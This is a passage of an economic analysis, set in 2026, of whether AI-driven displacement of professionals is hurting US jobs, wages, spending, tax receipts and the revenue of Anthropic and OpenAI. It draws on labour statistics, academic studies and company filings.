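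Automation can make it hard to keep everyone employed. It reduces firms' demand for labour, so at first real wages have to fall for everyone to find work. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise instead, and the central bank must accept some inflation. Later, weak spending by workers can push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, and the central bank can't set its rate that low. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour. These would support workers' incomes, and in the seven-firm model they would also reduce the incentive to automate.

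Central banks also can't use interest rates to target the industries where people are losing work. In *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada paper, AI causes unemployment in the short run unless the central bank stimulates spending. But lower rates might help a builder find a job quickly while doing little for a translator.

### Other reasons to slow automation down

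Beraja and Zorzi also find that firms automate too much, but they attribute this to displaced workers' limited ability to borrow rather than to lost sales, so it would happen even if the economy had only one firm. A displaced worker's income drops at first and partly recovers as the worker finds another occupation. Borrowing against that later income would help the worker get through the early years, but banks rarely lend much to people without a job. A dollar in those years is therefore worth more to displaced workers than to the firm, which compares present and future profits using the market interest rate. The firm automates too soon because it ignores this difference.

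They fit their model to American wages by occupation since 1980. Without any policy, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level. The best policy, a tax on automation, extends this to 22 years. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%, which is small but worthwhile. Giving displaced workers the same benefit through wage supplements would cost about $20,000 per worker.

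Their case is probably weaker for professional services than for factories or shops. Beraja and Zorzi note that language AI tends to affect skilled, higher-paid workers, who can borrow more easily. A consultant with savings and a valuable house can get through a year of retraining more easily than a cashier or a call-centre agent can.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, imagine people who can insure themselves against new technology before they know whether they will be workers or inventors. The winners would then have agreed in advance to compensate the losers, and everyone would welcome progress. Nobody can actually buy such insurance, partly because nobody can write a contract about an invention that doesn't exist yet. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that compensating displaced workers does what a good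 insurance market would have done, so it shouldn't count as interference with an efficient economy.

They describe two ways in which technology can cause unemployment. Employers may keep wages above the level at which everyone would find work, because people who feel fairly paid work harder. Or jobs may disappear faster than people can find new ones. In the seven-firm model, either would mean a low η.

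Korinek and Stiglitz are more optimistic about redistribution than Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, mainly because their aim is for workers to share in the gains from automation. A basic income fails in the seven-firm model because it doesn't change how much firms automate, but it can still spread the gains, though only if the government can raise the money cheaply enough. Korinek and Stiglitz are hopeful about the long run, when they expect the gains to go to whatever is in fixed supply, such as land, which can be taxed without reducing the amount of it.

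Their newer paper, *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), considers whether governments should steer innovation toward technology that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them. Steering brings larger benefits where the safety net works badly. As technology reduces the value of labour, steering at first becomes more worthwhile, but eventually it helps less and redistribution becomes the better policy. An automation tax has a similar limit. It can keep people in jobs that AI does slightly more cheaply, but if AI did the same work for a hundredth of the cost, those jobs would mostly be an expensive way of paying people an income.

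## American jobs, wages, spending and tax receipts in 2026

In Citrini's scenario, professionals lose their jobs, and then pay, spending and sales all fall. As of late 2026, this does not appear to be happening on a large scale in the United States, because unemployment has fallen and consumers spent freely over the summer. But pay is growing more slowly than prices, and employees' share of national income has dropped below half.

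| Measure | Latest figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% (November) | 4.5% a year earlier |
| Unemployment rate, graduates aged 25 and over | 2.4% (November) | 2.9% a year earlier |
| Payroll jobs | −6,000 (November) | +67,000 a month on average over the previous year |
| Job openings, as a rate | 4.6% (October) | 4.0% in December 2025 |
| Average hourly pay | +3.0% in the year to November | Consumer prices +3.8% in the year to October |
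| Consumer spending after inflation | Flat (October) | +0.1% in September |
| GDP after inflation, annualised | +4.3% (third quarter) | +2.2% in the second quarter |
| Output per hour in nonfarm business | +2.1% in the year to the third quarter | Low end of the past two years' range |
| Employees' pay and benefits, share of national income | 49.6% (third quarter) | No full year below 50% since records began in 1929 |

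### Low unemployment and little hiring

The unemployment figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Graduates do most of the work in law, consulting and software, so a fall in their unemployment rate is hard to reconcile with mass displacement in those fields.

The overall unemployment rate makes the job market look stronger than it is. The number of unemployed people fell by 913,000 over the year, but the number with jobs also fell, by 123,000. Unemployment dropped because about a million fewer people were working or looking for work. Part of that change may be statistical, since the bureau updates its population estimates each January without revising earlier months, and participation has barely moved since January. Retirement and lower immigration are more likely explanations than discouragement, since only 328,000 people had given up looking because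 they believed there were no jobs for them.

Employment in professional and business services, roughly 22 million, changed little in November. This figure is a poor measure of AI's effect because the category includes security guards, cleaners and temporary workers as well as lawyers and programmers. Employment at financial firms has fallen by 129,000 since its peak in May 2025, while legal employment has grown.

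Employers had 7.7 million openings in October, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). There were 0.9 unemployed people per opening, compared with the 1.7 Citrini had imagined. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, according to Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026). Citrini had expected AI to eliminate jobs in both fields. Together these increases exceed the national rise of 214,000, so openings in all other industries combined fell slightly.

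Despite the openings, employers hired at a rate of only 3.4% in October, while layoffs stayed near a historic low of 1%. Most people with jobs are keeping them, but people without jobs have fewer chances to get one. Low layoffs don't rule out displacement, especially of young people, because most of the lost jobs in the simulated labour market described at the start came from hiring that never happened. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* suggests that employers are cautious for a different reason, namely high interest rates and inflation.

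### Why the employment studies disagree

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of American workers, to compare employment in the occupations most and least exposed to AI within the same firms. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. An update with data to September 2025 raised the estimate to 16%. Employment of young software developers was nearly 20% below its peak.

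Older workers in the same occupations had no such losses, and pay barely changed. The fall in employment was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. Comparing jobs within a firm removes the effect of anything that hits the whole firm, such as a technology company cutting back after hiring too many people in the pandemic, but not of a shock that hits one kind of job at many firms. The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, for example, may have made companies cancel software projects. But the result also held when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and computing jobs, which makes that explanation less convincing.

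Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations, including accountants, lawyers, software developers and customer support staff. They compared workers who used chatbots with those who didn't, before and after the tools appeared, and ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. At that rate an employer would need 33 users to free up one person's hours, so the absence of layoffs isn't surprising.

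The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, looks at the whole American workforce instead. Its *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) measures how far the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release. Write s for an occupation's share of all workers, then and now. The index is

D = ½ × Σ |s(now) − s(then)|

so if programmers fell from 5% of workers to 4% and nurses rose from 5% to 6%, D would be one percentage point. After 33 months, the mix had changed by about one point more than it had at the same stage of the internet's spread. The faster change had begun before ChatGPT existed, and the lab found no clear disruption from AI.

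All three results can be true. Suppose 2 million Americans aged 22 to 25 work in the most exposed jobs. A 16% loss would be 320,000 jobs, or 0.2% of total employment. If all of them became unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by 0.2 percentage points. The actual rise would be smaller, because many would take other work or go back to university. The loss would barely change the Yale index. The Danish surveys sampled people who already had jobs, so they could easily miss graduates who never got one.

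Newer research has mostly had similar results. Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, reported in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) that unemployment had not risen systematically in the occupations where people use AI most. But they found that workers aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in those occupations, a result that was barely statistically significant. Anthropic has an interest in the question, though a slowdown in young people's hiring is not good publicity for the company.

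Studies of individual firms conflict more directly. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) found that American firms adopting AI cut their junior employment relative to other firms, mainly by hiring less. In the Ramp data described earlier, entry-level jobs rose 12% at the heaviest buyers of AI. The studies define adoption differently. Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for firms advertising jobs for people to integrate AI into their work, while Ramp counted payments to AI companies. Ramp's customers also include many young, fast-growing businesses, which hire juniors whether or not they use AI.

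The evidence that AI has affected young workers is, I think, suggestive on balance, while the evidence that it has affected experienced professionals is weak.

 Most of the data behind these studies end in 2025 or earlier, before AI agents could do a day's work on their own.

### Why labour's share fell

Pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Gross domestic income is everything people and firms earn from production. The BEA publishes the official series in its table of percentage shares of gross domestic income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has its own measure, which covers nonfarm businesses and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their labour. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) reports that the share by this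 measure was 63.9% in early 2000 and 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026. It then fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

The labour share is hourly pay times hours, divided by the price of output times the quantity. Rearranged, it equals pay after inflation divided by output per hour, so approximately:

change in labour share = pay growth − price growth − productivity growth

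Hourly pay rose by 3.0% over the past year and output per hour by 2.1%, so the labour share falls if firms raise their prices by more than 0.9%. Consumer prices rose by 3.8%. If firms' prices rose as much, the labour share would have fallen by 2.9%, or about 1.5 percentage points. The prices of American output rose more slowly in the third quarter, at an annual rate of about 1.8%, which would reduce the fall to about half a point. The calculation is rough because hourly pay excludes benefits.

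The labour share reached a record low this year, and prices rising faster than pay is a better explanation than AI. AI could lower the share by raising productivity without raising pay, but productivity growth was at the low end of its recent range, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so it doesn't explain the record low.

The labor share has also been falling for a long time. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Audoly, Guerin and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York post, compares the latest fall with those of the 2000s. It finds that the share has responded to the business cycle much as it did before, and that shifts of activity between parts of the economy contributed about as much as in earlier periods. Another New York Fed post, *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), links the long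 decline to the fall in the natural rate of interest, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. In its model, the same structural changes affect both.

AI can reduce labour's share of income without replacing any workers. Suppose a chip designer produces $100 billion of value added and pays $10 billion in wages, while the rest of the economy produces $1,000 billion and pays $550 billion. Labour's share is 51%. If demand for AI chips doubles the designer's value added, and every worker keeps the same job and pay with no new hires, labour's share falls to 47%. Something like this is probably happening now. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* reports that profits rose by $206 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $384 billion in the second. In an economy of $32.5 trillion, the third-quarter increase is about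 two-fifths of the growth in national income.

Some economists think people read too much into labour's share of income. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, objects that wages and salaries are only one part of what people receive from a growing economy. The 49.6% already includes benefits, which answers part of that objection. But it excludes what law firm partners and other business owners earn by working, and it is a share of gross income, which is measured before subtracting depreciation. Chips and software lose value quickly, so a boom in data centres lowers labour's share of gross income even if owners have no more left to spend after replacing them.

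### How much high earners spend

Consumers don't yet seem short of money. Household spending and private investment together grew at an annual rate of 5.8% in the third quarter. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes GDP's upward revision to consumer spending as well as data centres and software. *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) cites a forecast that growth will slow to 2.9% in the fourth quarter.

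Spending was weaker in October. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* shows it was flat after inflation, although incomes rose. Households saved 4.1% of their after-tax income, up from 3.6% in September. In Citrini's scenario, professionals who fear for their jobs start saving more, and the early data would look like October's. But people also tend to save part of a sudden rise in income, and one month of data is too little to show which explanation is right.

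Any effect of professional layoffs on consumer spending depends on how much of that spending comes from high earners. Citrini's claim that the top 10%, those with incomes above about $250,000, account for half matches an estimate by Moody's Analytics, an economic research firm, which put their share at 49.7% in mid-2024. Moody's estimates their spending indirectly, by using Federal Reserve wealth data to estimate their income and saving and then subtracting saving from income, so any error in the saving estimate carries over to the spending estimate.

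In the government's Consumer Expenditure Survey, a survey of what households bought, the top 10% account for only about a quarter of spending. That figure is probably too low, because rich households are less likely to answer surveys and tend to leave things out when they do.

A rough check suggests that half is too high. Based on the October data, total household outlays are $23.4 trillion a year. The top 10% is about 13.5 million households, so half of the total would be more than $850,000 each. A few very rich households raise the average, and the official total includes items such as medical bills paid by insurers, but that average is still high for a group that starts at $250,000.

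The top 10% also includes retired people and business owners, who don't depend on a salary. Much of their spending probably depends on share prices, which the AI boom has raised. A crash in AI shares could reduce their spending faster than AI layoffs would.

### From a lost salary to lost spending

People who lose their jobs cut their spending by much less than their income falls. Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending during Unemployment*, followed the bank accounts of Americans receiving unemployment benefits. Spending fell by about 6% when they lost their jobs and by another 12% when the benefits ran out. Benefits replace a smaller share of professionals' income. California pays at most $450 a week, 17% of the average salary in professional services. But professionals usually have more savings, and often a partner with a good income.

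Finding another job doesn't always restore the old income. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) studied men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs. Over their careers, they lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings if unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Workers therefore recover less of their income when many people lose their jobs at once, which supports Citrini's concern about speed.

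Suppose AI displaces a million professionals who each earn $135,000. They pay 30% in tax and cut their spending by 60 cents for each dollar of take-home income they lose. The effect over a year is:

| | No replacement | $450 a week for 26 weeks | New job at 60% of old pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost income before tax | $135 billion | $123 billion | $54 billion |
| Lost income after tax | $95 billion | $86 billion | $38 billion |
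| Lost spending | $57 billion | $52 billion | $23 billion |
| Share of household outlays | 0.24% | 0.22% | 0.10% |

A million more unemployed people would raise the unemployment rate by about 0.6 points. Economists would notice that quickly, but they would struggle to detect the lost spending. In October alone, the annual rate of consumer spending, not adjusted for inflation, rose by $64 billion, more than the largest loss in the table. National spending data therefore can't rule out a small demand effect from AI, and such an effect would show up in most other data first.

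Shareholders would also spend some of what the employers saved. If the whole $135 billion became profit, taxed at 21%, and shareholders spent 30 cents of each after-tax dollar, they would add $32 billion in spending. That is more than half of the loss if the professionals find no new jobs, and more than the entire loss if they find new jobs at 60% of their old pay.

October's rise in the saving rate is equivalent to about $122 billion a year, more than twice the largest loss in the table. Caution among people who keep their jobs could therefore reduce spending more than the layoffs do.

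### What wages pay in tax

The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the fiscal year ending September 2025. Individual income taxes brought in 51% of that, payroll taxes 33% and corporate income tax 9%. Wages make up about two-thirds of the income people report on their tax returns. If wages account for a similar share of individual income tax, then income and payroll taxes on wages together provide roughly two-thirds of federal revenue.

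The average salary in professional services, $134,864, shows what happens when pay becomes profit. Including the employer's payroll tax, it costs a firm about $145,200. The table uses 2026 rates for a single person with no children:

| | Paid as salary | Kept as taxable profit | Spent on AI equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income tax | $21,100 | $0 | $0 |
| Payroll taxes | $20,600 | $0 | $0 |
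| Corporate income tax | $0 | $30,500 | $0 at first |
| Total | $41,700 | $30,500 | $0 at first |

The government loses about a quarter of the revenue if the firm keeps the money as profit. It gets a little back when shareholders pay tax on dividends, but pension funds, charities and foreign investors own most American shares and pay little or no tax on them. The government temporarily loses all of the revenue if the firm buys servers, because companies can deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. The same happens if the money goes to an AI company that is still making losses.

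One percentage point of national income is about $325 billion. If that much moved from professionals' pay to taxable profit, federal revenue would fall by about $25 billion, or 0.5%. If none of the new profit were taxed, revenue would fall by $93 billion, or 1.8%. Citrini imagines a shift of ten points and tax receipts 12% below forecast. At these rates, a shift of ten points would reduce revenue by 5% to 18%, so Citrini's 12% is plausible if a shift that large is plausible.

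Nothing of that size has happened so far. In 2026 the labour share fell while total pay rose, and rising pay brings in more tax. October's growth in personal income came mainly from compensation, government benefits and income from assets.

A shift of income from pay to profit would affect Social Security sooner than the rest of the federal budget. Payroll taxes provide most of the program's income, and it receives none of the corporate tax. Its reserves would run out earlier even if total federal revenue stayed the same, unless Congress made up the difference.

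## Whether lost wages reduce what AI companies earn

Layoffs caused by AI could reduce AI companies' revenue in three ways. People who lose their jobs may cancel their AI subscriptions, and their former employers need fewer paid seats. If households then spend less, companies in general sell less and may cut their AI budgets. Cancelled subscriptions and lost seats would cost little compared with what Anthropic and OpenAI now earn. Budget cuts could cost far more, but a company that is still replacing staff with AI can spend more on AI than before even if it loses a lot of sales.

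### Who pays Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic earned $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites a preliminary figure of $16.8 billion, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the final $16,956 million from the amended filing. OpenAI earned $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic divides its revenue by how customers pay, while OpenAI divides it by who they are:

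| | Anthropic, January to September | OpenAI, July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $33.2 billion | $10 billion |
| Metered use | $26.3 billion (79%) | No figure |
| Subscriptions, including business seats | $6.9 billion (21%) | No figure |
| Consumers | Probably no more than 21% | About 50% |
| Businesses | Probably at least 79% | About 50% |

The Anthropic figures come from Sacra's *Anthropic*. Metered customers pay for each token they use. Anthropic doesn't separate individual plans from business seats, so consumers' share could be well below 21%. About 40 million customers who each spent less than $100,000 over twelve months provided 26% of Anthropic's revenue. They paid about $230 each on average, close to the price of a year of Claude Pro at $20 a month, but they include many small businesses.

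OpenAI began 2026 with about 60% of its revenue coming from consumers. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that businesses now provided most of it, according to 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026). By November she was describing an even split, according to 杨's *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (2026). That split fits the other numbers she gave. If business revenue doubled to $5 billion and consumer revenue rose 20% to $5 billion, the total grew from about $6.7 billion to $10 billion, which matches the 50% growth OpenAI reported.

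### Cancelled subscriptions and lost seats

OpenAI has more to lose than Anthropic if people cancel their subscriptions. But it has more than 100 million subscribers, and if a million professionals lost their jobs and all cancelled a $20 plan, OpenAI would lose $240 million a year, or 0.6% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. Many of them would probably keep paying, since people applying for jobs or starting to freelance have a good use for a chatbot.

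OpenAI's advertising revenue is more sensitive to household spending. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the company told investors to expect $2.5 billion of advertising revenue this year and $100 billion by 2030. Advertisers pay according to what they expect viewers to buy, so this revenue could fall if people spent more cautiously, even if most kept their jobs and nobody closed an account. The 2030 figure is very ambitious, as it assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, compared with 1.2 billion now. Anthropic has pledged to keep advertising out of Claude.

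When a client cuts staff, an AI company loses seat subscriptions but may earn more from metered use. Anthropic charges businesses $20 to $25 a month for a standard seat and $100 to $125 for a premium one. At the lower prices, a client that lets 300 people go would cancel $72,000 a year of standard seats or $360,000 of premium ones. A software vendor such as Salesforce faces the same kind of loss, but Anthropic may also be selling the AI that replaces the 300 people. Its revenue from the client rises if metered use grows by more than $20 a month for each standard seat cancelled, and an agent doing a professional's job would use far more than that. If the client buys the replacement from OpenAI instead, Anthropic only loses the seats.

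### A smaller budget with more AI in it

Anthropic's metered revenue could fall quickly if its customers ran short of money. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue.

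Citrini's essay gives an example of how an AI company can earn more when a customer spends less on staff. A company that spends $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI cuts its staff spending to $70 million and raises its AI spending to $20 million. Its total cost falls from $105 million to $90 million, while the AI company's revenue from it quadruples.

AI now takes up $20 million of the company's $90 million budget, or 22.2%. Suppose its sales then fall and it cuts spending on staff and AI in equal proportion. AI spending would return to $5 million only if the whole budget shrank by 75%, to $22.5 million, and few companies survive a fall that large.

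Suppose every company in the economy makes the same change, and each starts with sales of $120 million. Workers lose $30 million of pay per company. If they earn back 30% of that elsewhere, as in the seven-firm model, and cut their spending by 80 cents for each dollar they still lose, each company loses $16.8 million of sales, or 14%. If each company also cut its budget by 14%, it would spend $17.2 million on AI, still more than three times what it spent at the start. Further rounds of layoffs would increase the loss of sales, while spending by shareholders and AI companies would reduce it.

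But Citrini's example assumes fairly expensive AI. The company pays $15 million more for AI to save $30 million in wages, or 50 cents for each dollar. Stevens's estimates for freelance work were $0.03 to $0.30. At those prices the same layoffs bring AI companies much less revenue, and a smaller fall in the client's budget wipes out the gain:

| AI cost per $1 of wages replaced | AI spending | Total budget | Fall in budget that returns AI spending to $5 million | AI spending after a 14% fall |
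|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 (Citrini) | $20.0 million | $90.0 million | 75% | $17.2 million |
| $0.30 | $14.0 million | $84.0 million | 64% | $12.0 million |
| $0.10 | $8.0 million | $78.0 million | 38% | $6.9 million |
| $0.03 | $5.9 million | $75.9 million | 15% | $5.1 million |

At three cents, AI companies would gain almost nothing from economy-wide layoffs. The last column is too pessimistic when AI is cheap, because employers then save more and their owners would spend some of the savings. Still, Citrini's reply works well only if AI companies can charge a substantial fraction of the wages they replace.

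It also assumes that companies cut staff and AI equally. A manager can turn off an AI agent immediately, whereas dismissing people takes time and may require severance pay. If Citrini's company took every cut from its AI budget, a 17% fall in total spending would bring its AI spending back to $5 million. Citrini instead expects companies under pressure to buy more AI to protect their margins. Companies could do both, cutting wasteful AI use in the first weeks of a slump and replacing more staff with AI over the following year.

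Lost wages have a stronger effect on AI revenue as companies run out of people to replace. A company's AI spending equals a × B, where B is its budget and a is the share that goes to AI. In Citrini's example, a rises 4.7-fold while B falls 14%, so AI spending still rises. But a has less room to grow as it gets larger, and a share of 60% can't double. Once the company has replaced all the workers it is going to, a stops rising and each 1% cut in its budget reduces its AI spending by 1%, so an ordinary recession could reduce AI revenue.

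In the short run, lost wages probably won't hold back AI revenue much unless AI is very cheap. This is bad for workers, because AI companies would have a reason to worry about layoffs early if layoffs quickly hurt their sales. By Citrini's numbers, AI companies can keep growing for years while their clients' customers get poorer.

But AI companies also need growth, which makes them more fragile than the example suggests. Anthropic's commitments to buy and lease computing power had reached about $895 billion by its November filing. It expects to incur roughly half of that before 2031, or about $105 billion a year, compared with third-quarter revenue of $68 billion at an annual rate. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that about 70% by value of the deals in the October filing were non-cancellable. Anthropic has $147 billion of cash, short-term investments and available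 credit, so it could survive a bad year, but several years of flat revenue would cause serious trouble.

### Price cuts and open models

Citrini's company would also be back to spending $5 million on AI if the price of AI fell by 75% and it used the same amount. Such a price fall is much easier to imagine than a 75% fall in the company's budget. Anthropic's Opus 5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Its successor, Opus 5.5, costs $4 and $20, which is 20% less. Seven cuts of that size would reduce the price by 79%.

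Cheaper tokens are already costing Anthropic revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If customers had used just as much at the old prices, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Ten million people would have to cancel a $20-a-month plan to reduce quarterly revenue by the same amount.

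Anthropic's growth slowed sharply, from 144% in the second quarter. Mowshowitz blames a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals', and mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. OpenAI's growth rose from 18% to nearly 50%, which The Straits Times attributes to better models, AI agents and aggressive price cuts. Unemployment was falling, so lost wages are a poor explanation for Anthropic's slowdown.

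If OpenAI wins customers from Anthropic by cutting prices, its own revenue rises but the industry's does not. But the two companies' combined revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter, from about $18 billion to $27 billion, as use grew much faster than prices fell. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, expects this to continue. In an interview with Lauricella in *How Anthropic makes money*, he cites July data from Vercel, which provides tools for building websites. The average price per token fell by 13.6%, but Vercel's token volume rose by 59% and spending by 37%.

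If the lower price had caused all of that extra use, the price elasticity of demand would be about 3, ten times Anthropic's early estimate of 0.3. More likely, developers were giving AI more work anyway, and some had switched to cheaper models, which lowers the average price even if no vendor changes its prices. Use can't keep growing by 59% at a time, and when growth slows, price cuts of the same size will start to reduce revenue.

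Open-weight models also limit prices. Their developers publish the trained model, so any company with enough computing power can run it or sell access to it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its large Kimi K3 model in July. The American firm Fireworks runs it in the United States and keeps no customer data, which addresses two common objections to Chinese AI. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its own model on an earlier version of Kimi. Damodaran notes in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* that closed models give their makers more pricing power and may be harder for clients to leave, but cost more to build and maintain.

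Competition from other closed models can be just as damaging. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

Lower AI prices don't restore the lost wages. If Citrini's company switches to an open model that costs a tenth as much, its AI bill falls from $20 million to $2 million, but the workers who lost $30 million in pay are still out of work. The $18 million saved goes to the company or its customers. Many workers could therefore lose their jobs while AI companies earn disappointing revenue, without either causing the other.

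### Complaints about AI bills

Many companies were unhappy about their AI bills in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% reported AI cost savings below 10%. Matt Rogers, who runs the household-products company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential". Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have pulled back because of metered costs.

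An AI consultant told Axios that, according to an unnamed client, a company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. This secondhand story deserves some caution. The amount would have been about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter. Rolfes says Uber also had an AI bill it considered far too high.

Anthropic's revenue still grew by $5.4 billion in the quarter after these complaints. The complaints may have reduced that growth, since a customer who complains can ask for a discount. Anthropic offers lower token prices to customers who sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Forrester advises clients to resist long contracts. So far few customers have committed much, although Anthropic's contracted future revenue rose by $3 billion between June and September.

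Disappointment with AI and mass displacement by AI are different dangers for AI companies. A client that saves nothing with AI will cut its AI budget and keep its staff, who will continue to earn and spend. Citrini's scenario depends on AI saving clients a lot of money. Its example company saves 14% of its total cost, and if Bain's respondents measured savings in roughly the same way, a large minority of companies save far less. AI companies could face both problems at once if some industries cut staff while others gave up on AI, but a single client is unlikely to cause both.

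### The best case for AI companies

Damodaran argues that the largest AI market would come with the largest loss of well-paid jobs, and price helps explain why. If an AI company can charge half of what a client now pays for the human work, it earns $90,000 a year by replacing Citrini's $180,000 product manager. In the earlier support example, a client pays an outsourcing firm $12 an hour, or about $25,000 a year, for an agent in Manila. At half that price, the AI company would have to replace about seven agents to earn the same $90,000. AI companies therefore have good reason to pursue the work of lawyers, programmers and consultants, whose households also buy a lot of what other companies sell.

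Displacement is therefore a problem for investors even in scenarios where AI companies do well. The revenue that would justify today's share prices could come largely from replacing workers whose spending supports the AI companies' clients. OpenAI has an additional reason for concern because its advertising would target the same households.

Damodaran's connection might not hold if AI companies found enough customers for work nobody does now, possibly in scientific research. Anthropic reported in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched biological data for 21 hours and helped identify an enzyme system whose function is still unclear. A drug company might pay a lot for searches like that without dismissing anyone. But Anthropic hasn't reported significant revenue from scientific research, and AI companies don't publish how much of their metered revenue comes from replacing people.

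Political resistance may limit AI revenue before weak demand does. Damodaran expects rules that keep humans in some jobs even where AI has made them unnecessary, and higher taxes on large fortunes and perhaps on income from AI. He also expects some countries to make employers keep paying displaced staff for an extended period. If Citrini's company had to give its displaced workers half pay for a year, it would owe them $15 million, equal to its first-year savings. Some companies would then delay replacing workers with AI, which would reduce AI sales, but workers who did lose their jobs would have more to spend while looking for new ones.
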